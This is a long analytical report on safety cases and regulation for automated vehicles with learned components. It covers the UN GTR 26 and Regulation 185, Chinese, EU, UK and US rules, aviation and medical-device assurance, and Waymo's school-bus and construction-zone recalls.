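These frameworks list the claims a company thinks it has to support but contain little of the evidence. Aurora's, for example, includes a claim about detecting other road users, but not the miss rate at night or the tests the trucks failed. Companies have also hired outside firms, such as Germany's TÜV SÜD, to audit parts of their safety programmes. They usually announce the conclusion without releasing the auditor's report, so the public has to trust both the auditor and the company's choice of what to audit, although some regulators see more of the evidence.

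This secrecy is understandable, because a full case would reveal designs to competitors and weaknesses to attackers, and would give lawyers a list of risks the company knew about. Borg and colleagues faced the liability concern even though their system will never be in a real car. Their industrial partners were so worried about it that the researchers largely removed the record of who had contributed what. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking commercial cases for errors like those in SMIRK's case, which are visible only because the researchers published the figures.

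### The Nimrod review

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed the aircraft's safety case less than two years earlier.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger that killed the crew, which was that fuel could leak onto a very hot pipe. He found that a careful safety case would have caught it. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", yet the customer accepted the work as complete. Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and the people involved treated the safety case as paperwork to document that belief.

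This is the most damaging example for advocates of safety cases, because a long document gave everyone false confidence. A fleet of robotaxis with a good crash record could easily do the same. Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them to be shorter, easier to understand, written by the people who operate the aircraft, and renamed "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong.

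Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects more generally that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. She argued in 2011 that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as a good hazard analysis does. SMIRK's safety case illustrates her point, since the researchers considered children but overlooked the construction worker, even though they were open about their methods and had no product to sell.

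The usual response is to have someone else challenge the safety case. An independent reviewer can list every reason a claim might be false, and the developer must then answer each with evidence. This makes the search for counter-evidence part of the method. It works only if the reviewer has the time, the data and an incentive to object. SMIRK had a separate verification team and formal inspections of its requirements and data specifications, and the 3% limit still passed. A reviewer who relies on the developer's goodwill to get paid has even less incentive to object.

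### Can confidence be a number?

A decision to release a car would be easier if the safety case ended with a figure, such as 95% confidence that the car meets its target. Suppose a case depends on ten claims, all of which must be true, and an assessor is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the confidence that all ten are true is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$$

If a safety case depends on ten claims, each judged 95% likely to be true, the probability that all ten are true depends on how their errors are related. It is 95% if one shared mistake would make them all false together, and 50% if at most one of them could be false at a time. The assessor seldom knows which assumption is closest to the truth, and the 95% figures are only judgements.

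Researchers have proposed many ways of doing such calculations. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed them in 2017 and found that the techniques could produce implausible results and that their proponents usually supported them with a single worked example, without testing whether the numbers predicted anything. The percentage of a safety case that is complete can also mislead. Aurora reported this figure to investors for its first route before it launched driverless trucks in 2025. It is a reasonable way to track the work, but a case that is 99% complete may lack its most important claim.

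Ignoring doubt about the argument is worse, however. Suppose a case concludes that a system fails once in a billion hours, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong and the true rate is one in 100,000. The expected rate is then about

$$0.99 \times 10^{-9} + 0.01 \times 10^{-5} \approx 10^{-7}$$

per hour, a hundred times the claimed figure. Nearly all the expected failures come from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Further tests to bring the first figure down would therefore achieve almost nothing, whereas checking the argument could achieve a great deal.

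### Checking the claims on the road

UL 4600 addresses some of this with safety performance indicators. Each is a measurement with a threshold that a developer attaches to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is no longer justified, and the developer has to reopen the case even if nobody has been hurt.

Suppose a safety case claims that the detector fails to detect a nearby pedestrian for half a second or more in at most one encounter in 100,000. In a million encounters, the fleet should record at most about ten such lapses. If it records 20, the claim is very probably wrong, because a fleet that just met the limit would record 20 or more only about one time in 300. A developer who waited for injuries might need many more miles to learn the same thing.

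Indicators are the best answer to the criticism that safety cases are just paperwork, because data from the road can show that a claim in the safety case is false. They are much less effective against hazards that no claim covers. They also depend on the fleet detecting its own mistakes. A car can often detect that it missed a pedestrian a moment earlier, because the person appears in later images or in the lidar data. But if every sensor missed the person and the car drove past without touching them, the mistake is not counted.

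## What regulators require for approval

A company can write a safety case for its own use, but it increasingly needs one to get permission to sell or run its cars. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which make a safety case compulsory. The other main duties, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, are an audited safety management system, credible test environments, monitoring after release and an on-board data recorder. (A safety management system is the set of processes by which an organisation finds, controls and reports risks over a product's life.)

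The forum adopted two texts because countries control vehicle safety in different ways. The two, Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) and UN Regulation 185, have largely the same technical requirements.

### Approval in advance and self-certification

In Europe and Japan, an authority examines each type of vehicle before anyone may sell it, a procedure known as type approval. Under a 1958 treaty, countries that apply a UN Regulation recognise each other's approvals, so a car approved in Germany doesn't need a second approval in Japan. UN Regulation 185 falls under that treaty.

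The United States does not approve cars before they go on sale. The manufacturer certifies that a car meets the federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, can test it, investigate defects and force a recall once it is on sale. GTR 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that the US has joined, which sets technical requirements but no approval procedure. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that after the vote each member should start putting all or part of the text into national law, and must explain in writing if it cannot. GTR 26 does not bind manufacturers until a country puts it into law.

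The treaty a country has joined doesn't always match how it regulates vehicles. China has joined only the 1998 treaty but approves vehicles in advance. Australia has joined the 1958 treaty but issues no type approvals, as its delegate noted in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

### When the UN rules take effect

UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. Both reports treat the two texts as one.

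Countries have six months from the United Nations (2026) treaty notice of 30 July to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation enters into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027, so no car could have an approval under it in early December 2026. GTR 26 needed only the June vote, and it applies to manufacturers from the date each country sets in its own law.

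| Text | Adopted or published | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| GTR 26 | 24 June 2026 | When a country puts it into national law |
| UN Regulation 185 | 24 June 2026 | About 30 January 2027, if too few countries object |
| Guidance on both | Still a draft | Vote possible in March 2027 |
| China's mandatory standard | 30 July 2026 | 1 July 2027 for new types, 1 July 2028 for all |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | May 2024 | Government aims for full operation in late 2027 |

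GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives the date for the guidance. If the schedule holds, the first applicants under Regulation 185 will have to work from a draft.

### A competent and careful driver

The central requirement is that an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* summarises it.

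Neither half of the requirement is defined numerically. The draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the driver as a general concept for comparison, and manufacturers explain how they have defined and applied it. They may model a reference driver, compare behaviour with what careful drivers do, or combine the two, and the guidance favours no approach in advance.

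That choice can decide whether a car passes. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, and the reference driver brakes at 6 m/s². A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops after 30 m, just in time, while one who reacts in 1.25 seconds hits the pedestrian at about 34 km/h. An automated car that hits the pedestrian at 20 km/h does worse than the first driver but better than the second, and a manufacturer could defend either reaction time. Both models also leave out much of careful driving, such as slowing down beside a row of parked vans before anybody appears.

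The German trade press article *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos* (Autohaus) calls the UN rules' demands on driving skill modest. That is fair if authorities accept a slow reference driver, but the rules don't require them to accept one.

### One application from file to approval

Suppose a company wants European approval for a robotaxi with a learned pedestrian detector and a learned planner. The robotaxi would drive in one city, by day and night, but not in snow or on flooded roads. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, gives the most detailed public account of the requirements the company would face, going through the January 2026 draft of GTR 26 paragraph by paragraph. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* reports that the changes made between April and June were mostly editorial, apart from some to fallback behaviour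 and data recording.

The company's file begins with a description of the system and its operational design domain. The authority then audits the company itself. It checks who is responsible for safety decisions, how the company manages risks and suppliers, and whether staff have the right training. Under the draft guidance reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority should also verify how the company engages its people in a culture of safety. Such an audit should catch problems like those at Uber, which cut the number of operators per car from two to one and whose supervisors failed to look at the camera footage.

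The company also has to test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and show that its simulator is credible. The draft's requirements extend to the qualifications of the people who work on the simulation software. For this robotaxi, the company would need to show that its detector makes roughly the same mistakes on simulated images as on real ones, because otherwise simulated miles are weak evidence about the detector.

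The safety case brings these results together as claims, arguments and evidence. It must cover ordinary driving, critical situations, system failures and what the car does at the edge of its domain. It must also address every "reasonably foreseeable" scenario, though the draft doesn't specify how many scenarios are enough. An independent reviewer then assesses the case, but the draft leaves open whether that person may work for the manufacturer.

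The authority assesses the case and can run confirmatory tests on a track or road. These tests are too few to measure a failure rate, but they can check particular claims. For example, if the company claims that its detector finds people in dark clothing at night, the authority can test it with a dummy in dark clothing on an unlit track.

If all this succeeds, the authority grants the approval, and other countries that apply the regulation recognise it. Whether the company may run a taxi service still depends on national traffic and licensing law.

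### What the car has to record and report

The recorder stores time-stamped events and detailed data from around the time of a collision. A May 2026 amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) proposed making camera images mandatory from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. The working party adopted a revised version that month. Seven seconds of images before the crash in Tempe would have covered the whole period in which Uber's car repeatedly reclassified the woman it hit.

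Manufacturers must notify the authority quickly of critical events, send short-term reports on significant ones, and report periodically on trends. These rules have at least one gap, according to a reading that GlobalAutoRegs attributes to SAE, the engineering standards body. Manufacturers must report a car that fails to reach a safe stop when it needs one, but not a car that stops successfully in a dangerous place, because the regulation never defines an unsafe place to stop. For example, if a robotaxi halted just beyond a bend on a fast road, its manufacturer would not have to report it unless somebody hit the car or another reporting duty applied.

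### Why the rules rely on argument and audit

Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This makes sense for learned components, which can pass one test and fail a similar one. Engineers can infer a lot about braking at 90 km/h from a test at 100 km/h, because braking performance changes smoothly with speed, but a detector that finds a dummy in a blue coat may miss one in reflective strips. Publishing a set of tests would also encourage developers to train on those scenarios, and no track can reproduce enough rare events to measure a death rate.

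The disadvantage is that the outcome depends heavily on the assessor. The SMIRK case described earlier had a separate verification team and formal inspections, but neither caught a limit three times looser than the written one. An authority with few machine learning specialists could easily miss a similar discrepancy in a commercial file many times as long.

### Who objected

No major car market opposed the UN's driverless vehicle rules. In Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), the secretary of the UN working party lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US among those that endorsed them. The sharpest criticism came in response to NHTSA's request for comments.

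The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adoption but objected to much of the content as a model for US law. It pointed out that nobody can yet measure the competent and careful driver, and that a flat ban on causing collisions does not account for sensor limits and the physics of stopping. It complained that the draft sets no deadline for the authority's review and no way to appeal, and argued that no country has the expertise to assess safety cases in the depth required. It also feared that US courts would let plaintiffs obtain the whole file.

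The paper's point about expertise is strong. Its preferred alternative to the driver standard is weaker, because regulators would rely on the absence of unreasonable risk, which is no easier to measure.

Consumer Reports (2026) also objected that the driver benchmark needs objective criteria, but drew the opposite conclusion about oversight. It argued that without independent assessment, a safety case would be a documentation exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough. It also wanted companies to report the miles their systems drive, because crash counts mean little without them. Consumer Reports has the better argument, since under a reporting rule without mileage, outsiders could calculate a driverless crash rate only for Waymo.

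In a smaller dispute, the group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The working party postponed the proposal, noting that the draft already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists.

### China's mandatory standard

China helped write GTR 26 and quickly turned it into binding rules. Its standard GB 44721-2026 is dated 30 July 2026, and the industry ministry presented it on 4 August, according to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*. The standard replaces a voluntary one from 2024 and applies to Level 3 systems, which can ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't need a person to take over.

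China's standard also uses a competent, attentive human driver as its benchmark. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes three layers of checks: a review of the company, an audit of its safety file, and third-party tests in simulation, on a proving ground and on the road. GTR 26 leaves such tests to each country's discretion, so China's standard is stricter here. The Chinese standard also adds scenarios suited to Chinese traffic and requires companies to tell users plainly what the system can't do.

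China also specifies where a car should stop after a failure. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 4 car should look for a safe area or the roadside, and may stop in its lane only if the failure is severe. The car still has to find the roadside using whatever perception still works.

SESEC's account mentions no requirements for training data, loss functions or any other part of the learning process. The third-party tests are of the car's behaviour, regardless of what produced it.

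### The European Union and its AI Act

The European Union has had its own approval act for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Its requirements are much the same as those in the UN rules: a safety management system, traffic scenarios, checks on simulation tools and reports from cars in use. A 2026 amendment revised the act's definitions, including that of automated valet parking.

Unlike the UN rules, the 2022 act suggests an indicative acceptable level of risk for market entry, one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is roughly 2.7 times as safe as the average US driver. By the $3/n$ rule, confirming this level by driving would take 30 million hours without a death. The manufacturer therefore has to use other evidence to argue that the system meets it, and the assessor has to judge that argument in the safety case.

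The EU's AI Act mostly leaves self-driving cars to vehicle law. Only a handful of its articles apply directly to the products in one of its lists, which includes motor vehicles and aircraft. Under these articles, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes future rules for those products. The requirements include risk management, logging, human oversight, robustness, and training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative.

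A carmaker does not have to prove to an AI regulator that its training data are representative, but it may have to prove something similar to a vehicle authority if the Commission adds such a requirement to the approval rules.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 grew out of a joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which proposed new legal roles and checks. A company must take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat is not liable for driving offences that result from the system's control of the vehicle. For journeys with nobody in the driving seat, a licensed operator must look after the vehicle.

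In Britain, a vehicle needs technical approval and then separate authorisation as self-driving. The safety principles used for authorisation must be designed to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, Shoosmiths expects the UN rules to inform technical approval, with British authorisation, licensing and in-use regulation applying in addition.

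The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to give false safety information or withhold it. This addresses what went wrong after the Cruise crash in San Francisco more directly than any technical requirement could. The Act contains nothing specific to learned components, so a hand-written driving system would face the same test as a neural network.

### US federal and state law

US federal motor vehicle safety standards don't test how well an automated system drives. Many date from the 1970s and 1980s and were written for the hardware of the time, as NHTSA acknowledged in the Federal Register (2026). A car that has ordinary controls and meets the standards can use any automated driving system without federal approval. A car with no steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption.

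NHTSA's main powers over driving performance apply after release. It requires companies to report certain crashes, and it can seek a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk. Turning GTR 26 into a federal safety standard would be difficult, because US law requires such standards to be objective and to concern the vehicle's performance, whereas a safety case is a document. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation suggests a separate regulation on documentation, with audits instead of pre-release approval. NHTSA was still exploring the subject in October 2026, when it submitted a paper with potential chapters on safety cases and management systems to the UN drafting group (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

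States fill some of the gap, but their requirements differ. California's motor-vehicle department issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial use, and another agency licenses passenger services. Texas required no permit for years. Under a 2025 law, companies there need state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially, but they obtain it largely by certifying their own compliance.

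States also act faster than federal regulators can through a recall. California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash. In a survey that Consumer Reports cites, 52% of US adults wanted their local government to keep its say over automated vehicles, and 21% did not.

### Aviation and learning assurance

Aviation regulators approve aircraft before they enter service and have always examined the software itself. Under the established standard, developers trace each piece of code to a requirement, but this doesn't work for a trained network.

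The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes learning assurance in its place. It means planned, documented steps to show that the developers found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model will work on new data. EASA's guidance of March 2024 replaces the engineer's V with a W, because developers verify the model once after training and again after installing it on the aircraft's computer:

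1. Write requirements for the learned part and define the conditions in which it will operate.
2. Collect data and check that they cover those conditions.
3. Choose the type of model, the loss function and the performance measures, and record the reasons.
4. Train the model and verify it on data kept back for the purpose.
5. Convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again.
6. Check the data and the whole learning process against the original requirements.

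In the third step, the applicant should explain how the loss function relates to the performance measures. For example, a developer who minimises average error would have to explain why the average is a suitable goal when some errors are far more dangerous than others. None of the vehicle rules described above covers training in that much detail.

The guidance also asks applicants to quantify how well the model will generalise, which is demanding given how little the existing theorems can guarantee.

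EASA's guidance covers systems that assist a pilot or work with one. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or systems that act without human supervision, and it isn't binding. EASA took the first step towards formal rules in November 2025, when it published a proposal on trustworthy AI that draws on the AI Act's requirements. It invited comments until February 2026. A further proposal is meant to adapt the general provisions to particular areas of aviation.

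SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE are jointly writing the industry standard for the same task, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. It was still a draft in late 2025 after several delays. Its first version focuses on models that learn from labelled examples and do not change once in use.

The US Federal Aviation Administration has moved more slowly. Its 2024 roadmap sets out principles, such as starting with low-risk uses and separating models fixed after training from those that keep learning. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, so applicants can't use it to show compliance. Approval of a learned component in the US therefore depends on what the company and the agency agree for each project.

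### Medical devices before sale

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical devices that pose more than a low risk before they go on sale. How much evidence it wants depends on the route:

| Route | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market |
| De Novo | A new kind of device with low or moderate risk is reasonably safe and effective |
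| Premarket approval | A high-risk device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials |

The FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices by 2025, nearly all through the 510(k) route, which compares a new device with one already on the market. For image-reading software, the evidence is often a test on stored scans, sometimes with a study of how doctors perform with and without the software. Because the earlier device may itself have been cleared by comparison, a new product can differ greatly from the last device in the chain that anyone tested on new patients.

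The De Novo route has produced better evidence. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor reading the image. The manufacturer ran a trial in primary-care clinics and analysed 819 patients, of whom 198 had the disease. The system detected the disease in about 87% of those 198, against a goal of 85% set beforehand, and correctly cleared about 90% of the patients without it, against a goal of 82.5%.

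Medicine can use pass marks like these because the condition is common among the people being screened. With 198 cases, the detection rate varies randomly by about five percentage points either way, which is tolerable. At the human rate of fatal crashes, a carmaker would have to drive about 18 billion miles to observe 198 of them. Separate goals for missed disease and false alarms also prevent a good average from hiding a dangerous error rate. A harm-weighted loss tries to do the same in training, but a developer can often meet both goals by adjusting the alarm threshold of an ordinary model.

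The FDA has begun to ask about training too. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that applications describe the training data, the model's design and any loss functions, and report performance for relevant groups of patients. In the EU, independent bodies assess most AI-based medical software, and the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to it directly, whereas they do not apply directly to cars. The Act originally set August 2027 as their starting date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

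### Whether any regime requires safety-aware learning

None of these regimes requires safety-aware learning by name. No rule requires a developer to weight missed pedestrians more heavily, train a policy under a safety constraint or use a safety filter during training. The UN rules are technology-neutral by design.

The evidence these regimes demand is hard to produce with a model that is good only on average. Detector A in the first example, which missed a fifth of pedestrians at night, could not support a claim that the car drives carefully after dark. Its developer could add night images, install a lidar or keep the car off the road at night, and an assessor should accept any of these if the numbers are good enough. Developers face the most pressure to change the training itself when a learned planner controls the whole drive, because less of the system around it can make up for its mistakes.

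EASA's question about the loss function is the closest any regulator has come to requiring safety-aware learning, and it is a better approach than a mandate. Mandating harm-weighted losses or constrained policies would force companies to adopt techniques whose benefit on real roads nobody has measured. Asking developers to justify their objective takes little effort, and a company that had never considered which errors its training favours would have to find out before applying for approval.

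## Changing a learned system after approval

A driving system that never changed would become less safe, because streets change. Shops sell new kinds of scooter, road crews lay out closures in new ways, and the operator moves into new cities and onto freeways. In *The DevSafeOps Dilemma*, a review of research on updating automated cars, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) add that a developer has to react quickly when monitoring reveals a hazard. But all the evidence for a release concerns one version of the software, and each update makes some of that evidence out of date.

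Nouri and colleagues describe a conflict between software companies' habit of releasing often and the automotive standards, which require rigorous analysis and testing. They note that some developers have put speed first, and give the example of an aircraft maker that rushed changes to an existing model, which led to deaths and a worldwide grounding. In their view, developers can still update continuously if they treat safety as a condition of every release.

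### How a repair can cause a fault elsewhere

In a hand-written program, an engineer can change one rule and look up which other parts use it. A neural network uses the same parameters for many different situations. Suppose one step of training raises the network's output $f(x)$ for an image $x$. Its output for any other image $x'$ then changes by about

$$\Delta f(x') \approx \eta\, \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x')$$

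where $\eta$ is the step size and the gradient $\nabla f$ lists how strongly the output responds to each parameter. The change is near zero only if the two images depend on the parameters in unrelated ways, and nobody can tell that by looking at the images.

In an invented example, a model with only three parameters decides whether a car should wait for a stationary vehicle. It adds 0.4 if the vehicle is yellow, 0.3 if its lights are flashing and 0.6 if it blocks part of the lane, and the car waits if the total is at least 1. A yellow school bus with flashing lights on the other side of the road scores 0.7, so the car wrongly drives on. Training on pictures of such buses adds 0.2 to each of the weights for "yellow" and "flashing", which raises the bus's score to 1.1. The score of a white recovery lorry that blocks part of the lane with its lights flashing also rises, from 0.9 to 1.1. The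 car now waits behind the lorry indefinitely, though the new pictures included no recovery lorries.

Retraining a network on the new cases alone can also make it lose abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Developers therefore mix the new examples with the old ones. This protects performance in situations that the old data cover, but not in situations that the network happened to handle well without being trained on them.

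### From an incident to a new release

The usual cycle runs as follows:

1. A car, a member of the public or a regulator reports an incident, and the company restricts the fleet if the danger is serious.
2. Engineers look for the cause and search the fleet's recordings for similar situations, since one recording is too little to train on.
3. They add these cases to the training data, often with simulated variations, and retrain the network.
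4. They run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that whatever used to work still does.
5. They install the new version on a few cars, and then on more.
6. They monitor the fleet for the old fault and for new ones.

In the fourth step, a total score doesn't show how many failures the new version fixed and how many it introduced. Suppose the old version fails 100 of 100,000 test scenarios and the new one fails 80. The new version may have fixed 20 failures and caused none, or fixed 60 and caused 40. In the second case, engineers need to examine each of the 40 new failures, because a few of them could do more harm than all 60 that were fixed.

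Repeated attempts make a test easier to pass. If engineers test 20 retrained versions, all unsafe, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Testing the final candidate on fresh data would avoid this, but fresh data on rare situations is scarce.

Staged release mainly catches common faults. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that a new fault occurs less than once in a million miles takes about three million miles of driving without that fault. Waymo's whole California fleet would cover that distance in eight days at the rate it drove in the third quarter of 2026. A first stage with 5% of the cars would need more than five months, which is longer than any company waits to repair a known danger.

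### A school-bus fault that came with an update

On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's lights were flashing and its stop arm was out. Waymo gave this explanation in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 cars.

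Waymo's engineers changed how the software predicts other vehicles' movements, and the cars began to misbehave around school buses. Waymo did not state whether the new prediction method involved retraining, so this may not have been a failure of learning, but it is the same kind of side effect that retraining can cause.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Media reports prompted the regulator to begin investigating on 17 October, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while looking into a rise in such events. On 30 October a company committee decided to release a repair ahead of the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The formal recall followed on 10 December, 23 days after the last car received the new software.

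The filing's only information about testing is that the rollout followed "successful validation". Waymo did not list the scenarios, the number of runs or the pass mark.

The Austin school district disputed the repair almost at once. By late November it had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that five of them came after Waymo's 5 November letter assuring the district that the updates were in place. In one of the five, a student was still crossing the road. Some of those cars may not have had the new software yet, because the rollout had only begun on the day of the letter, but that can't explain a further violation on 1 December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined the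 Texas authorities' request to suspend service. By late January the district had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026).

### Whether the school-bus repair worked

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. NHTSA found that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after the repair was supposedly complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

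Both statements can be true. The fault covered by the recall was active for about two months before the repair, while the period after the repair includes about nine months of school. If there had been 20 incidents before the repair and 30 after, most would have come after it, yet the monthly rate would have fallen by two-thirds. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with real figures.

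Waymo's statement also has gaps. The months since March include the summer holidays, when school buses hardly run. A citation also requires a camera on the bus and police who follow up the footage, so some incidents may not lead to citations.

Later incidents can also have a different cause. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one from 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. Its software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

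In that case, the software could not identify with confidence what it had detected, and the human backup gave the wrong answer. The car did not mistake itself for an obstruction. So the November repair may have removed the fault it was meant to remove, and satisfied a narrow reading of the recall, without making the cars reliable around school buses. Tests after such a repair should check that the car stays stopped until the bus's signals are off, whatever might cause it to move.

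### Construction zones, before and after the remedy

The second case concerns a weakness that had probably been in Waymo's cars all along. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 cars and software going back to March 2022. The weakness became dangerous once Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in late 2025.

In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided in June to issue a recall. It said the cars entered construction zones because the software sometimes failed to recognise them and sometimes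 gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

A company may declare a recall before it has a repair. In the first version of its filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements in general terms. It described them in the amended version of 2 July. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down is the kind of cautious default that was missing in the earlier crashes. Waymo also changed how it handles planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

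Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, nine days after it began installing the update, and all the cars had it by 29 June. Neither version of the filing reports any test of the remedy, either in simulation or on a closed road.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Starting 11 November, California's motor-vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from all state freeways. In Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), a department spokesman calls the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment present. He told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that they had done so after the restrictions and corrective actions that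 followed the May incidents.

Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries. It paused freeway driving in its other markets too, but kept operating on city streets. The ban remains until the company shows the department that it has corrected the problem.

Two more recalls followed, each covering 4,488 cars, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One deals with closed freeway lanes and lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo had no final remedy by the end of the month, so it kept the cars off freeways in the meantime. The other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had repaired before filing the recall. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* adds that Waymo described the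 recalls as standard steps in its approach to safety.

The department had enough reason to act without a precise failure rate, because a known danger to road workers had recurred after a repair and Waymo could continue most of its service without freeways. It is harder to judge whether the June remedy had any effect.

### Incidents without a denominator

The June filing lists 13 incidents over 38 days in spring, and the new recall lists 11 over 40 days in autumn. Neither count comes with the number of closures that the cars handled correctly, so the incident rate per closure is unknown. If the cars had met three times as many closures in autumn, that rate would have fallen by about 70%, even though the counts are similar. The counts are also hard to compare because Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period and the June filing refers to other events without counting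 them.

The 13 incidents in the June filing were also clustered on three dates, with seven on one day. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same badly marked closure, so the 13 incidents may represent only a few independent failures. A small change in where road crews put their cones could then double the count or reduce it to zero.

The school-bus figures have the same problem. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that cameras on Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. Waymo's 20 violations in the first third or so of the school year suggest about 55 in a full year, just under 1% of the total. Per encounter with a stopped school bus, Waymo's cars pass illegally less often than the average driver if they account for 3% of all encounters, but about four times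 as often if they account for 0.2%.

Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses improperly before it decided on the recall, so the company evidently considers such rates relevant. The filing does not include Waymo's own rate. To judge either repair, an outsider would need the number of encounters with active school buses and closed lanes before and after the repair, for each software version. Total mileage, which consumer groups have asked for, would help less because few miles involve a school bus.

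### Three ways to control changes

Regulators in different industries deal with changes at different points:

| | US robotaxis | US medical devices with a change plan | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a change | The company decides by itself | The company follows a plan that the regulator authorised earlier | The company obtains approval for the new version |
| If a change goes wrong | Recall, another update or a state restriction | Recall or enforcement, and a new application for changes outside the plan | Mandatory corrective action, which may include grounding |
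| Main weakness | Outsiders learn little about the tests | The plan has to anticipate the side effects | Known faults may stay in service longer |

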